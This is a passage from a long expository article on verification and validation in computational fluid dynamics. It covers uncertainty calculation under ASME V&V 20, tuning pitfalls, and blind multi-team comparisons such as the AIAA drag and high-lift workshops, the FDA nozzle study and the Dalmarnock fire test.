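The organisers of a second Stanford conference therefore began with the experimental data. At a meeting in September 1980, they set out to choose trustworthy experiments and store the results on magnetic tape in a standard form, according to the *Correspondent Report on the Initial Meeting*. A position paper for the conference, *Experimental data needs for computational fluid dynamics* (1981), stressed that experimenters must measure the conditions at the start and edges of a flow completely enough to define a test case. Otherwise, anyone computing the flow has to guess how the fluid enters, and the error from a wrong guess can be mistaken for a fault in the turbulence model.

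About 190 people from 18 countries returned in September 1981 to see the computations. *The 1980-81 AFOSR-HTTM-Stanford Conference on Complex Turbulent Flows* (Kline, Cantwell and Lilley, 1981) contains 187 plates comparing computed results with measurements. Eleven specialists summarised the results for the different classes of flow. A committee of nine, including Roache, had the task of judging the comparisons, which the editors called unenviable.

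A plate could show how far a computation missed the measurements but not why. Suppose a group computes that the flow behind a step rejoins the floor 5.5 step heights downstream, but the measured distance is 7 (invented figures). A poor turbulence model, too coarse a grid, or a wrong guess about the inflow could each produce this gap.

Comparing the groups' results helped only a little in separating numerical errors from errors in the models. Brian Launder and Wolfgang Rodi organised several groups to run related versions of the k–ε model, which tracks the energy of the eddies and the rate at which it dissipates, with various numerical methods. If two groups solve exactly the same equations for the same flow and get different answers, at least one of them has made a numerical error. But the groups' versions of the model differed, which could also explain different answers, and groups that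 agree may share the same numerical error. Each group would have had to estimate its own numerical error for each flow to separate the two kinds of error. The Journal of Fluids Engineering did not require such estimates until five years later.

In a follow-up project in the 1990s, the organisers chose several flows that were easy to compute but hard to model, so that a disagreement was more likely to come from the turbulence model. They still found gaps in the data. Stanford University's *Collaborative Testing of Turbulence Models* describes one experiment on air flowing round a bend, in which the researchers had shaped the opposite wall and sucked air through it. Neither their paper nor the thesis behind it gave the wall's shape or the amount of suction, which made it difficult to compute the whole flow.

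### The AIAA guide and the validation ladder

In 1992 an AIAA committee with members from six countries began to standardise the vocabulary and methods of verification and validation. It copied its definition of validation word for word from the US Department of Defense, and extended the department's definition of verification to cover the accuracy of the numerical solution. The committee's document, published in 1998, was the first such document from any engineering society. The AIAA ranked it as a guide, the lowest of its three levels, because the methods were still at an early stage.

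The definition concerns how accurately a model represents the world, so validity is a matter of degree. Oberkampf and Trucano (2000), in *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, call it untenable to describe a model of a complex engineering system as simply valid or invalid, and quote the statistician George Box: "All models are wrong, but some are useful." They also warn that software engineers use "validation" differently. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defines it as testing that a program complies with its specified requirements. A flow program could pass that test without being compared with any measurement, if its requirements didn't include such a comparison.

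The guide recommends testing a model on a ladder of experiments, because a good experiment on a complete machine is often impractical. The four levels are the guide's, and the jet engine is an illustration:

| Level | Jet engine example | Physics involved | What engineers can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | The running engine | Everything at once | A few quantities, often with no stated uncertainty |
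| Subsystem | A real combustor on a test rig | Usually three or more interacting kinds | The most important conditions |
| Benchmark case | A simplified combustor built for the test | Two or three kinds | Most conditions, usually with uncertainties |
| Unit problem | A small, smooth flame in a tube | One difficult kind | All the important conditions, accurately |

The tests at the top of the hierarchy are the most relevant but the hardest to interpret. Companies run them on tight schedules and budgets to find out whether the hardware works, and rival suppliers may have reasons to withhold some information. A unit problem shows much more clearly whether one part of the model is right, though its hardware rarely looks like an engine.

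A model can also pass every test of individual components and still fail on the full system. For example, the flame may heat the combustor wall, making it expand and change the airflow. A test with a cold wall would miss this effect. In *Recent Developments in Verification and Validation*, Roache (2006) is willing to consider calling a system validated after tests of its components and their interactions. He acknowledges the worry about unexpected interactions, and says that many people have made a good case for requiring experiments on the full system.

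### Experiments designed to test a model

Researchers had traditionally run experiments to understand a phenomenon or to find the constants in a model, and they often left out information that a simulation needs. Poor relations between experimenters and the people who ran simulations made this worse. Oberkampf and Trucano trace the open rivalry between the two groups, at least in the United States, to a 1975 article called "Computers versus Wind Tunnels".

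They want the two groups to plan validation experiments together. The experimenters should measure everything the program needs as input, including the exact dimensions of the hardware, and estimate the uncertainty of every result. If possible, they should repeat simple experiments at another facility. An instrument that always reads 2 per cent too high will give repeatable results in one laboratory, but repeating the experiment in a second laboratory may reveal the error.

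When an input to the simulation wasn't measured in the experiment, engineers usually take a plausible value from a handbook. Oberkampf and Trucano prefer to assign the input a range of likely values and run the simulation many times. If the computed drag varies by 3 counts across those runs, the engineer knows that the missing measurement makes the drag uncertain by that amount.

Oberkampf and Trucano also object to the usual practice of drawing a computed curve through measured points and declaring the model validated if the two "generally agree". Errors can be hard to see on a graph. On a plot 10 centimetres tall with a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, an error of 20 per cent appears as a gap of 2 millimetres. Such graphs normally give no estimate of the numerical error in the curve, and often none of the experimental error in the points. Oberkampf and Trucano propose measuring agreement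 with a number that accounts for both. In 2002, only two of the works they cited on such measures dealt with engineering flows.

### The V&V 20 calculation

The ASME standard of 2009, V&V 20, provides such a measure. The engineer subtracts the measured value D from the simulated value S:

E = S − D

E is called the comparison error. It mixes the errors of the simulation with those of the experiment. Freitas divides the simulation's share into model error, numerical error and input error, the last of which comes from values such as the speed of the incoming air. Rearranging gives

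model error = E − numerical error − input error + measurement error

The engineer knows E but can only estimate how large the last three errors are likely to be. The standard describes each by a standard uncertainty, which is an estimate of its standard deviation, and combines them into a validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

This gives a smaller total than adding the three directly, because independent errors are rarely all in the same direction. The formula needs a correction if the errors are not independent, as when engineers use the same faulty speed reading both to set up the simulation and to convert the measured force into a drag coefficient.

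Suppose that the wing with a computed drag of 290 counts has a measured drag of 275, so that E is 15. The grid study gave a band of ±2.5 counts, which becomes a standard uncertainty of 1.25. The standard uncertainty in the angle of the wing is 0.05 degrees, and the computed drag changes by 60 counts per degree, so the input uncertainty is 3 counts. The uncertainty of the measurement is 4. (All these figures are invented.) Then

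u_val = √(1.25² + 3² + 4²) = 5.15 counts

Freitas writes that the model error lies within E ± u_val with an unspecified degree of confidence. If the combined error follows a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, doubling u_val gives about 95 per cent confidence. The model error is then 15 ± 10.3 counts, or about 5 to 25, so the engineer can be fairly sure the model overestimates the drag.

If the measured drag were 284, E would be only 6 counts and the range for the model error would be about −4 to 16. The engineer could not tell whether the model overestimates the drag, underestimates it or gets it exactly right. The comparison would only suggest that the model error is probably no larger than 16 counts, which may or may not be good enough for the design.

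A difference smaller than the uncertainty therefore does not prove that a model is good. A careless experiment makes agreement easier to achieve because its uncertainty is larger. If the measurement uncertainty were 12 counts instead of 4, the first comparison would give a range from −10 to 40, and the model's overestimate would no longer be detectable.

The formula also shows where more effort would help. Eliminating the grid error would reduce u_val only from 5.15 to 5.0, whereas halving the measurement uncertainty would reduce it to 3.8, so this engineer should spend the remaining money on better wind tunnel measurements.

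The standard uncertainty of 1.25 counts depends on the assumption that grid errors follow a Gaussian distribution, in which 95 per cent of values lie within about two standard deviations. The standard therefore divides the band of ±2.5 counts by two. The researchers who found that the grid convergence index covers about 95 per cent of past cases assumed nothing about how the errors were distributed. If every error within the band were equally likely, the standard uncertainty would be 1.44 counts. Here that would raise u_val only to 5.2, but the choice of distribution matters more when the grid error is the largest of the three.

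A bigger concern is that grid error has the same size and sign every time the engineer runs the same case on the same grid, so it isn't random. Richardson extrapolation suggested that 290 counts is about 2 too high, but a band of equal width on either side doesn't reflect that.

Engineers may also leave the input uncertainty out of the formula and treat the inputs, including any errors in them, as part of the model. The range in the first example then narrows to between about 7 and 23 counts, but it describes the error of the equations together with that particular set of inputs. Freitas calls this combination a strong-sense model. A single comparison tests only this combination, and engineers need a collection of such tests before they can call the general equations validated.

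### Errors that cancel and errors that tuning hides

V&V 20 deals fairly well with a numerical error that hides a model error. In the pipe example, where errors of 130 and 140 pascals nearly cancelled, a good grid study would have put a band of about 160 pascals around the computed loss, so the engineer would have seen that agreement to within 10 pascals proved very little.

The calculation can't separate two errors in the model that cancel each other. If a turbulence model makes the friction drag on a wing 15 counts too high and the pressure drag 15 counts too low, the total will match the measurement even though both parts are wrong. Stanford University warns of a similar problem in a boundary layer that starts at 2.65 times the speed of sound. The skin friction coefficient stays nearly constant along the surface because the effects of rising pressure and changing Mach number happen to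 balance. A program that missed both effects could still predict the friction quite well.

The best remedy is to compare more quantities, such as friction and pressure separately, and to use the lower levels of the ladder, where fewer effects can cancel. The organisers of the follow-up project could also use direct numerical simulations of simple flows, which became available after 1981. These simulations let researchers check individual turbulence-model terms that nobody can measure directly.

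Tuning is harder to deal with because turbulence models need it. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) describe tuning, which they call calibration, as a very effective way to estimate poorly understood physics, such as how a structure's joints deform, and say engineers take a similar approach to turbulent flames. But they do not call it validation. The data used to set a constant cannot also provide an independent test of it.

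In 1975 Reynolds described a Stanford program that predicted heat transfer from a surface with air blowing through it, including the rapid changes after the blowing stopped. He said that all the program's empirical adjustments were essential to its success. In a more elaborate version, the researchers set one constant by matching the simpler version's results, so the agreement between the two versions was partly a result of this tuning.

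In a high-speed mixing layer, two streams at different speeds meet and mix. At the 1981 conference, no method could predict how compressibility affects this flow unless its users inserted arbitrary coefficients that depended on the Mach number. The same was true in the follow-up project, although by then researchers were working on terms with some physical basis. A coefficient chosen to fit the data for one mixing layer reproduces that data, but this is no reason to trust it for other flows.

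Tuning on a coarse grid does further damage. On the medium grid, the wing's computed drag was 296 counts, against a measured 275. Suppose an engineer adjusts a constant in the turbulence model until the drag on that grid falls by 21 counts to match the measurement. If the adjustment has the same effect on every grid, the fine grid will now give 269 counts, and the exact solution of the tuned equations will give 267. The adjusted constant offsets the medium grid's 8 counts of error, so a later user who runs a finer grid on a faster computer will get a less accurate drag.

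Even so, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers could not agree whether to check the numerical error before or after calibrating and validating the model. Roache reports that its members were still divided after ten years of work on a book about simulating rivers, bays and other flows with a free surface. Engineers often have to calibrate a river model because nobody can measure the roughness of the whole bed. But as the wing example shows, this does not justify calibrating before the grid study.

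Engineers can guard against tuning by withholding some measurements. The 1981 conference included a flow over a step with a sloping upper wall as a predictive case. The measurements appeared in a journal in 1985.

### Outside the tested range

Validation measures a model's error only at the conditions tested. An engineer who wants to use the model under other conditions has to argue separately that its error will stay acceptable. This argument matters most when nobody can run the real test. Oberkampf and Trucano's examples include the failure of a nuclear reactor's containment building and a fire spreading through a high-rise office block.

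Engineers find it hard to judge how far a new case lies from the tested ones. In the Stanford follow-up, most methods predicted skin friction close to the values from a well-known formula for flat plates at up to eight times the speed of sound. The same generation of methods failed to predict the effects of compressibility in the mixing layer at much lower speeds. An engineer could not have foreseen this from a list of tested Mach numbers, because the type of flow mattered more than the speed. Reynolds describes a similar limit on the simpler boundary-layer methods, which were extremely useful in engineering but could not handle strongly curved surfaces or turbulence in the incoming stream, both of which are important on turbine blades.

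A case can be new even when each of its values falls within the tested range. Suppose engineers have tested a wing at high speed with a small angle to the air, and at low speed with a large angle. An aircraft that pulls up sharply at high speed combines high speed with a large angle, which they have not tested together. A strong shock may then make the flow separate from the wing, which happened in none of the tests. The engineers could fit a curve to the model's errors in those tests and extend it to this case, but the curve would contain no information about the separation.

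Roache would leave interpolation, and even some extrapolation, to expert judgement. That is reasonable when the same physical effects dominate in the tested and untested cases, and engineers could hardly work otherwise. Relying on experts is much harder to justify when a new effect may appear, because they have no measurements of it to guide them either.

Roache does not accept more simulations as a substitute for experiments. In 2004 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop on validating models "with or without experimental data", where it proposed averaging the results of many simulations. Roache replied that without experiments there is no validation. He also showed that averaging can fail as a test of numerical accuracy. For example, the wing's drag averages 302 counts across the three grids, much further from the extrapolated value of 288 than the 290 on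 the finest grid.

### Models of open natural systems

In 1994 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in the journal Science that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true, which is much stronger than its meaning in CFD. They pointed out that natural systems are open and that scientists never know all the conditions that affect them. Different models can also fit the same observations, so a correct prediction supports a model but doesn't prove it.

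A groundwater model can make a correct prediction even if its assumptions about the rock are wrong. Suppose a contaminant reaches a well after ten years, as the model predicted. The rock may be as porous as the modellers assumed, or it may be twice as porous with twice as much water flowing through it, since the travel time is the same in both cases. But the two cases differ in how much water the rock holds, and may differ in travel time once somebody starts pumping. Oberkampf and Trucano describe validation of groundwater models as "extremely difficult, if not impossible", partly because so little is known about the ground.

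Oberkampf and Trucano agree that no test can prove a physical model correct. Validation, as the AIAA defines it, instead measures how accurate the model is for a stated use. A wing model with an error of 5 to 25 counts is false in some respects, but a designer who can tolerate 30 counts can still use it. Roache goes further and doesn't object to calling a climate or astrophysical model validated on weak agreement, provided the agreement is quantitative and useful.

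This answer works well for the wing, because engineers can build it, control the air around it and repeat the measurement. For a natural system, it works only if the stated use resembles something people can observe. A groundwater model may be good enough to predict next year's water level in a well with twenty years of records. If the same model is used to judge whether a nuclear waste store will leak over the next ten thousand years, stating that use doesn't supply the missing measurements. For that purpose, Oreskes and her colleagues have the better argument, and calling the model validated would mislead anyone who understands the word in its everyday sense.

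## Blind comparisons among expert teams, 2001 to 2026

A V&V 20-style comparison usually tests one simulation by one team. Another competent team, given the same wing, might choose a different grid, program or turbulence model and get a different drag. Since 2001, organisers in aviation, medicine and fire safety have measured these differences by giving many teams the same flow to compute. In some of these studies the teams worked blind, submitting their results before they could see the measurements.

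### The first Drag Prediction Workshop

In June 2001 the AIAA held a workshop to find out how well CFD predicts the forces on an aircraft. *Summary of Data from the First AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* describes the test case, a wing and body typical of an airliner, called the DLR-F4. Participants had to compute its drag at 75 per cent of the speed of sound and a fixed lift. They had to use one of the grids supplied, but could add results from their own. The comparison was not blind, because drag measurements from three European wind tunnels, of 281, 288 and 289 counts, were already publicly available.

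*Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Drag Prediction Workshop* (Hemsch, 2002) covers 35 solutions from 14 programs. The median drag was 293 counts, about 2 per cent above the average of 286 measured in wind tunnels, but the lowest and highest solutions were about 270 counts apart.

Hemsch measured the scatter using the median distance of the solutions from their own median, so that a few outliers couldn't distort the result. He multiplied this distance by 1.483 to estimate the standard deviation, assuming a Gaussian distribution. The estimate was 21 counts, which means half the solutions lay within about 14 counts of the median. With the outliers counted in full, the standard deviation was 51 counts. Designers typically want to know drag to within 1 count, with about 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence level, the uncertainty in a solution from this group was about 42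 counts.

Seven solutions fell outside Hemsch's limits for total drag, pressure drag or friction drag. They came from six of the 14 programs, so he could not attribute them to one or two bad programs. The ready-made grids made no significant difference to the median or the scatter, although some participants complained that these grids did not suit their programs.

He then compared three groups of solutions. Some used structured grids, whose cells form regular rows, and others used unstructured grids, whose cells can join up in any pattern. The Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model adds one equation to the average flow equations, and the other models in the comparison add two. The average drags, in counts, were as follows:

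| Turbulence model and grid | Pressure drag | Friction drag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spalart–Allmaras, unstructured | 162 | 123 | 284 |
| Spalart–Allmaras, structured | 162 | 138 | 299 |
| Two-equation, structured | 172 | 126 | 298 |

On structured grids, the two kinds of turbulence model agree on the total to within 1 count, but only because differences of 10 and 12 counts in the parts nearly cancel. Comparing only the totals would hide the effect of the choice of model. The first two rows use the same turbulence model but differ by 15 counts, all in friction. Hemsch attributes this to the type of grid, but the first row comes from only three programs and the second from two, so differences between the programs could be the cause.

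### Why common grids did not remove the scatter

Later workshops tried to find where the scatter came from. Morrison, in *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Fifth AIAA Drag Prediction*, gives enough detail to compare their grid studies:

| Year | Aircraft model | Measurements available beforehand? | Solutions | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | DLR-F6 | Yes | 16 | 3 |
| 2006 | DLR-F6 with a fairing | No | 20 | 4 |
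| 2009 | Common Research Model with tail | No | 24 | 3 |
| 2012 | Common Research Model | Yes | 44 | 7 |

In 2003 each team in the grid study ran a coarse, a medium and a fine grid. The scatter among their results was much smaller than in 2001, but it did not shrink as the grids became finer, as it should have if discretisation error had caused most of it. The participants suspected that the scatter came from the places where the flow separated from the surface, especially the corner between wing and body.

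The 2003 workshop also tested whether CFD could predict the extra drag from adding engine housings. This is the difference between a run with the housings and a run without them, so errors shared by both should cancel. In one detailed set of computations, the extra drag still came out 11 to 16 counts too high at the workshop's chosen lift. The housings added another region of separated flow, where the wing meets the engine's support, and errors in computing that region couldn't cancel because they occurred in only one of the two runs.

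For the 2006 workshop, engineers designed a fairing that kept the flow attached in the corner between wing and body, but the scatter on the fine grid did not improve. The workshop also included two wings without a body, and none of the solutions for these was an outlier. This suggests that the teams could agree on a simple enough flow. Morrison later showed that the scatter as a share of total drag had been virtually the same in 2003, 2006 and 2009.

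The organisers of the 2012 drag prediction workshop gave every team the same sequence of grids, from about 640,000 points to 138 million. *Summary of Data from the Fifth AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* reports that the common grids reduced the scatter in the results, but some solutions still contained a large bubble of separated flow that did not exist in the wind tunnel.

Results on a common grid can still differ, because two programs that solve the same equations can have different errors on it, like A and B in the earlier wing example. In 2012 the cells also differed, because the organisers had joined the same points into five kinds of grid to suit different programs. The teams also used five turbulence models, some in several variants, and different equations give different answers however fine the grid is.

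People also made mistakes. After the 2012 workshop, the organisers let teams re-examine and resubmit their results, and several sent corrections. This was useful for research, but the published scatter may be smaller than the scatter in the teams' first answers.

All these comparisons concerned cruising flight, which is relatively easy to compute. When an airliner flies at a steeper angle, a shock on the wing can make the flow separate, and the aircraft's tendency to pitch up or down changes abruptly. According to AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII (DPW-7)* (2024), only five solutions at the sixth workshop matched the measurements beyond that point. A plot in AIAA's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024) shows that at the seventh workshop, the programs' results agreed until well into the change in pitching and then spread widely. The curves in that plot also agree well with the wind-tunnel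 measurements near cruise, but partly because they were shifted to match them there.

The eighth workshop took place in San Diego in June 2026, and one of its seven working groups dealt only with the source of the scatter. AIAA promised to publish the results afterwards. The subject still needed a working group after 25 years, which suggests how hard it is to trace a disagreement between large programs.

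### Predicting maximum lift

An airliner lands with flaps and slats extended, and its designers need to know the greatest lift it can produce before it stalls. The AIAA began a separate series of workshops on predicting this lift in 2010. At the first workshop, 21 participants submitted 39 sets of results (Rumsey, Long and colleagues, 2011, *Summary of the First AIAA CFD High Lift Prediction Workshop*).

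At the fourth workshop, in January 2022, the organisers grouped the teams by method. Tecplot's *Thoughts on the 4th High Lift Prediction Workshop* (2022) reports that RANS simulations typically had too much separated flow on the outer wing at maximum lift. Teams that computed the large eddies did better, using either LES with an approximate rule for the flow next to the wall or a hybrid of RANS and LES. Aerospace America reports that several organisations using these methods, on grids with roughly 100 million to 2 billion unknowns, accurately predicted the maximum lift measured in a British wind tunnel.

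RANS turbulence models are probably wrong near stall, but the grids make this hard to prove. Cadence's *Insights on High Lift Prediction Using Current Generation CFD Technology* reports that RANS results on fixed grids generally did not settle, and that near stall even the finest grids allowed no conclusion about which grids were suitable. Eddy-resolving results were closer to the measurements on the whole, but it is too strong to call these methods right, because their results were not yet consistent from team to team and the teams using them still lacked firm rules for building their grids.

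By the fifth workshop, in August 2024, LES with a wall rule was no longer unusual. *WMLES Technology Focus Group Summary* (Kiris, 2024) lists 12 active teams. *Committee Summary* (AIAA, 2024) reports the organisers' preliminary finding that RANS programs agreed on velocity profiles but diverged near separated flow.

Work for the sixth workshop shows how a worse RANS calculation can look more accurate. Wegener (2026) computed the flow over a wing at 27 degrees. During the first stage of the solution, the lift drifted slowly down and a Λ-shaped patch of separated flow was absent. The patch appeared only after a stronger solver brought the iterations to convergence. If a real wing at this angle has no such patch, a team that stopped early would have come closer to the measurements. In *Case 1 HeldenMesh RANS* (2026), fixed grids gave more lift than grids adapted to the flow, and so looked more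 accurate. The presenters did not trust this advantage and thought the adapted grids seemed to capture more of the flow.

### Experts and beginners in the FDA study

The aircraft workshops attract specialists, so they can't show whether beginners would do worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected some evidence on this when it studied simulations of medical devices that carry blood. It asked teams to compute the flow through a nozzle, a tube 12 millimetres wide that narrows to a throat 4 millimetres wide and 40 millimetres long. The tube widens gradually at one end of the throat and suddenly at the other. Twenty-eight groups submitted results.

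The FDA gave the groups the nozzle's dimensions, the fluid's properties and five flow rates, with Reynolds numbers from 500 to 6,500 in the throat. The groups chose everything else, including the grid, the length of tube to simulate and whether to use a turbulence model. Three laboratories measured the velocities in real nozzles, and the organisers removed the groups' names before comparing the results.

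Choosing a turbulence model for the nozzle is difficult, even though its shape is simple. At a given flow rate, the Reynolds number in a round tube is inversely proportional to the tube's width, so when it is 6,500 in the throat, it is about 2,170 in the wide tube. Flow in a pipe usually stays smooth below about 2,300, so the fluid can arrive smooth and become turbulent further on. A RANS turbulence model may add false mixing where the flow is still smooth, while a simulation without one may miss the later turbulence unless it resolves the eddies.

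The participants also rated their own expertise. Some self-described experts had results far from the measurements, while some self-described beginners came close. At Reynolds numbers of 500 and 3,500, more beginners than experts produced results that agreed well with experiment. These counts don't show that beginners are better, because they don't allow for how many participants called themselves beginners, and a self-rating measures confidence as much as skill. But they are a good reason not to accept a simulation just because an expert made it, particularly as the flow at a Reynolds number of 500 is smooth and should have been the easiest of the five.

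Only 11 of the 28 groups were willing to predict how much the nozzle would damage blood cells, which is what a device maker most wants to know.

### Forecasting a fire before lighting it

In 2006, fire researchers furnished a flat in a high-rise building in Dalmarnock, Glasgow, filled it with instruments and burned it. In *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test One*, Rein, Torero and colleagues (2009) report on seven teams' attempts to forecast the fire. Rein and colleagues gave every team the same detailed description before the test, and the teams worked independently. Earlier blind studies of fire models had used much simpler cases, without breaking windows or several pieces of burning furniture.

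The forecasts varied greatly. A fire is harder to predict than the flow over a wing, partly because heat from one burning object ignites the next, which releases more heat. In an invented example, two teams assume that the heat output grows with the square of time, a common rule. One expects it to reach 1 megawatt after five minutes, and the other after two and a half. If there is enough air, the heat output of the second team's fire will be four times the first's after five minutes. Both teams could then solve the equations for the smoke and hot gas perfectly and still disagree about whether anyone could survive in the room.

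Engineers' predictions probably vary less in ordinary building design than they did at Dalmarnock, because countries such as New Zealand and Sweden now recommend how fast a design fire should grow and how large it should become. This agreement does not make it easier to predict how a particular flat will burn.

### What changes when teams know the answer

*Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One*, by Rein, Jahn and Torero, compares the forecasts with simulations made after the test. With full access to the temperatures, smoke data and camera footage, modellers could reproduce the fire to a certain degree, though *Posteriori Modelling of Fire Test One* calls even this very challenging. As with any calibration, such a match is not an independent test.

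An engineer who knows the answer can bias a result without intending to. If the computed drag is far from the measurement, the engineer looks for a mistake, tries another grid and questions the turbulence model. If it is close, the engineer stops. Suppose that each reasonable attempt has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 counts. One attempt then has about a 20 per cent chance of landing within 5 counts of the measurement. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one does so is

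1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Two engineers in three could therefore report an error below 5 counts, although their method is no better than before. (Real attempts share many errors and are not independent, so the chance would usually be lower.)

*Posteriori Modelling of Fire Test One* points out that each additional measurement leaves the modeller less freedom to make this kind of adjustment. An engineer can easily adjust a simulated fire to match one temperature, but matching the temperatures, smoke and air flow throughout a room is much harder.

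Whether knowing the answer distorted the drag workshops is less clear. If many teams in 2003 had adjusted their work to match the published drag, their results should have bunched together more than the blind results of 2006 and 2009, but the relative scatter was about the same. This is weak evidence because the aircraft and grids differed between workshops, but it fits the large scatter of 2001, when everyone could have looked up the drag.

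Withholding the measurements is still an easy way to keep teams from adjusting their results to match. In 2009 the teams had to submit their results months before the wind tunnel tests, so nobody could have known the answer. *Summary of the Second AIAA Stability and Control Prediction Workshop* (Simmons, Lofthouse and Vicroy, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement for a more recent workshop on aircraft stability, in which the organisers released the tunnel data only at the meeting.

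### When the teams agree

Even blind teams that agree can all be wrong. The clearest example is the 2001 workshop, where the lift was fixed and each team had to tilt the aircraft until it produced the required amount. The teams' median tilt was −0.26 degrees, with a standard deviation of only 0.13 degrees. Wind tunnel tests gave 0.18 degrees, with a difference of 0.04 degrees between the highest and lowest results. The teams' median was therefore more than three of their standard deviations from the measured value. At a given angle, the programs would have produced about 10 per cent too much lift, even though their median drag looked fine.

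A simple formula shows why more teams would not have helped. Write each team's result as

result = true value + S + e

where S is an error that all the teams share and e is the team's own. Averaging n independent results shrinks the typical size of the second error by √n, but leaves S unchanged. The scatter contains no information about S either, since S moves every result by the same amount. Only something outside the group, such as an experiment, can reveal it.

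Hemsch used the tunnel measurements in this way for drag. He removed the outliers in total drag, which left 30 solutions, and divided 21 counts by √30 to get 3.8 counts. With the uncertainty of the tunnels included, the difference between simulation and experiment was 7 ± 9 counts. He rightly concluded that the simulations were validated only to about 9 counts. That may be optimistic, because some solutions came from the same program, so the 30 are not independent. If the 14 programs are a fairer count, the range widens to about ±12 counts.

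The shared error could come from the wind tunnel tests rather than the simulations. Wind tunnels have walls and supports that a simulated aircraft in open air does not, so engineers correct the measurements for their effects. Similar corrections in three tunnels could be wrong in the same way. One working group for the 2026 drag workshop dealt with the test environment.

Turbulence models are an obvious source of shared error among the simulations. In 2012, 27 of the 44 solutions used the Spalart–Allmaras model. If that model misplaces the separated flow, those 27 solutions may agree on the wrong location, and a majority vote would reject the few correct solutions. At the sixth workshop, only five solutions matched the measurements at steep angles, so following the majority would have been a mistake.

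### Testing teams or testing equations

Much of the evidence suggests that these workshops mostly test teams and their procedures rather than the equations. Teams agreed better on plain wings than on whole aircraft, common grids reduced the scatter, and several teams found errors once they saw everyone else's results. Aerospace America reports that getting programs with the same turbulence model to agree is possible in two dimensions but difficult in three. Since the model's equations are the same, the disagreement must come from somewhere else. The scatter in drag at cruise is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the equations are.

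Independent mistakes are a less convincing explanation near stall, where many RANS teams using different programs predicted too much separated flow in the same part of the wing. Such mistakes would be unlikely to produce the same error. Grids that were too coarse might explain it, but the turbulence models are at least as likely a cause.

The distinction matters less to a customer, who buys the team and its procedures along with the equations. The customer also usually gets only one answer, without 34 others to show whether it is an outlier. Hemsch had this situation in mind when he called for agreed best practices and quantitative "sanity checks" to catch outliers before anyone uses them.

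## How an engineer checks a single result today

An engineer with only one finished run can still test it against conservation laws, hand calculations and further runs of the same program. ERCOFTAC, a European association for research on flow, turbulence and combustion, collected advice on how to do this in its *Best Practice Guidelines* (2000). It commissioned them because European companies urgently wanted such a document, and academics, users and software vendors contributed. The guidelines offer roughly the 20 per cent of general rules that cover 80 per cent of problems, and they end with a checklist.

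ERCOFTAC wanted separate analyses of the same problem, using the same physics, to agree. Analyses that agree can still be wrong, as happened at the 2001 drag workshop, where the teams' results for the tilt of the aircraft were close to one another but incorrect. NEA (2005), a review of such guidelines by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, reports that General Motors considered general guidelines inadequate and wrote its own for each subsystem it simulated. That works for a company that simulates similar parts repeatedly, but an engineer with an unfamiliar flow has to start from the general rules.

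### The inputs

The easiest check is to look at the inputs, and later checks are of little use if the program computed the wrong problem. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, also puts this check first. According to its *Problem Definition*, a wrong set-up is the most common cause of difficulty with CFD software, and failure to read the manual is the most common cause of a wrong set-up. Ansys' *User Errors* partly blames managers who give a project too few resources or assign a complicated job to a beginner.

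Suppose an engineer wants the pressure loss per metre for water flowing at 2 metres per second in a smooth pipe 50 millimetres wide. The engineer reads back the program's values, which should be a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds and a width of 0.05 metres. If the program has treated the drawing's millimetres as metres, the pipe is 50 metres wide, but it looks the same on screen because the picture scales to fit. The engineer can test several inputs at once by checking the mass flow, which is density times speed times cross-sectional area. It should be 1,000 × 2 × 0.00196, or 3.9 kilograms per second, and the oversized pipe would carry a million times as much.

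Unexamined default settings are another common problem. *Best practice guidelines*, a textbook chapter with almost the same title as ERCOFTAC's document, warns that commercial programs have many default settings, so a user can get results without knowing what the program is doing. An inexperienced user may then produce "very nice graphs" that are far from a prediction of the stated problem. The chapter recommends making an active decision about every setting.

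The engineer also checks the type and position of each boundary. An outlet just behind a valve may cut through a swirl, allowing fluid to flow back in. The program has not computed the temperature or turbulence of this incoming fluid, so it has to use assumed values. Velocity arrows pointing inwards at the outlet show the backflow, and moving the outlet downstream usually prevents it. NAFEMS also suggests looking at the solution after one or a few iterations, when a set-up error may already be visible.

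Reading the inputs back catches slips of the keyboard but not false beliefs, such as taking a rusty pipe for a smooth one.

### Whether the program had finished

The engineer next checks whether the program stopped too early. There are no universal metrics for this, according to Ansys' *Judging Convergence* (2009). Engineers usually look at the residuals first, but Ansys reports that some flows have settled once the residuals fall by three or four orders of magnitude, whereas swirling flows regularly keep changing significantly after five or six. NASA tells users of Wind-US that complicated shapes may limit the drop to about two orders of magnitude. The drop also depends on the starting guess. A guess that satisfied the grid equations perfectly would produce no drop at all, according to Simcenter STAR-CCM+'s *Judging Convergence*, so an engineer who restarts a finished run shouldn't wait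 for one.

Knowing where the residual is large often helps more. Every cell has a residual for each equation, as *3 Criteria for Assessing CFD Convergence* explains, and a single total can hide a region where the residuals are large. NASA recommends looking first at the location of the largest residual when a run crashes or converges too slowly. Sometimes the cause is a few badly shaped cells, where second-order formulas make the values oscillate indefinitely. A first-order formula would damp the oscillation but smear the whole flow, and the manual for the commercial program Simcenter STAR-CCM+ says that accepting the oscillation is often better. That is reasonable if the cells are far from anything that affects the quantity of interest.

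The quantity of interest must also have settled, and residuals are a poor guide to whether it has. *Lessons Learned from Residuals vs. Physics in CFD Convergence* (2025), an anonymous blog post by girish_2025, describes a run whose residuals fell as they should while the computed lift swung by nearly 8 per cent. The post gives few details, but software manuals include warnings about the same problem. The Simcenter STAR-CCM+ manual shows a large simulation in which lift and drag levelled off at different times, so the engineer has to decide which matters more.

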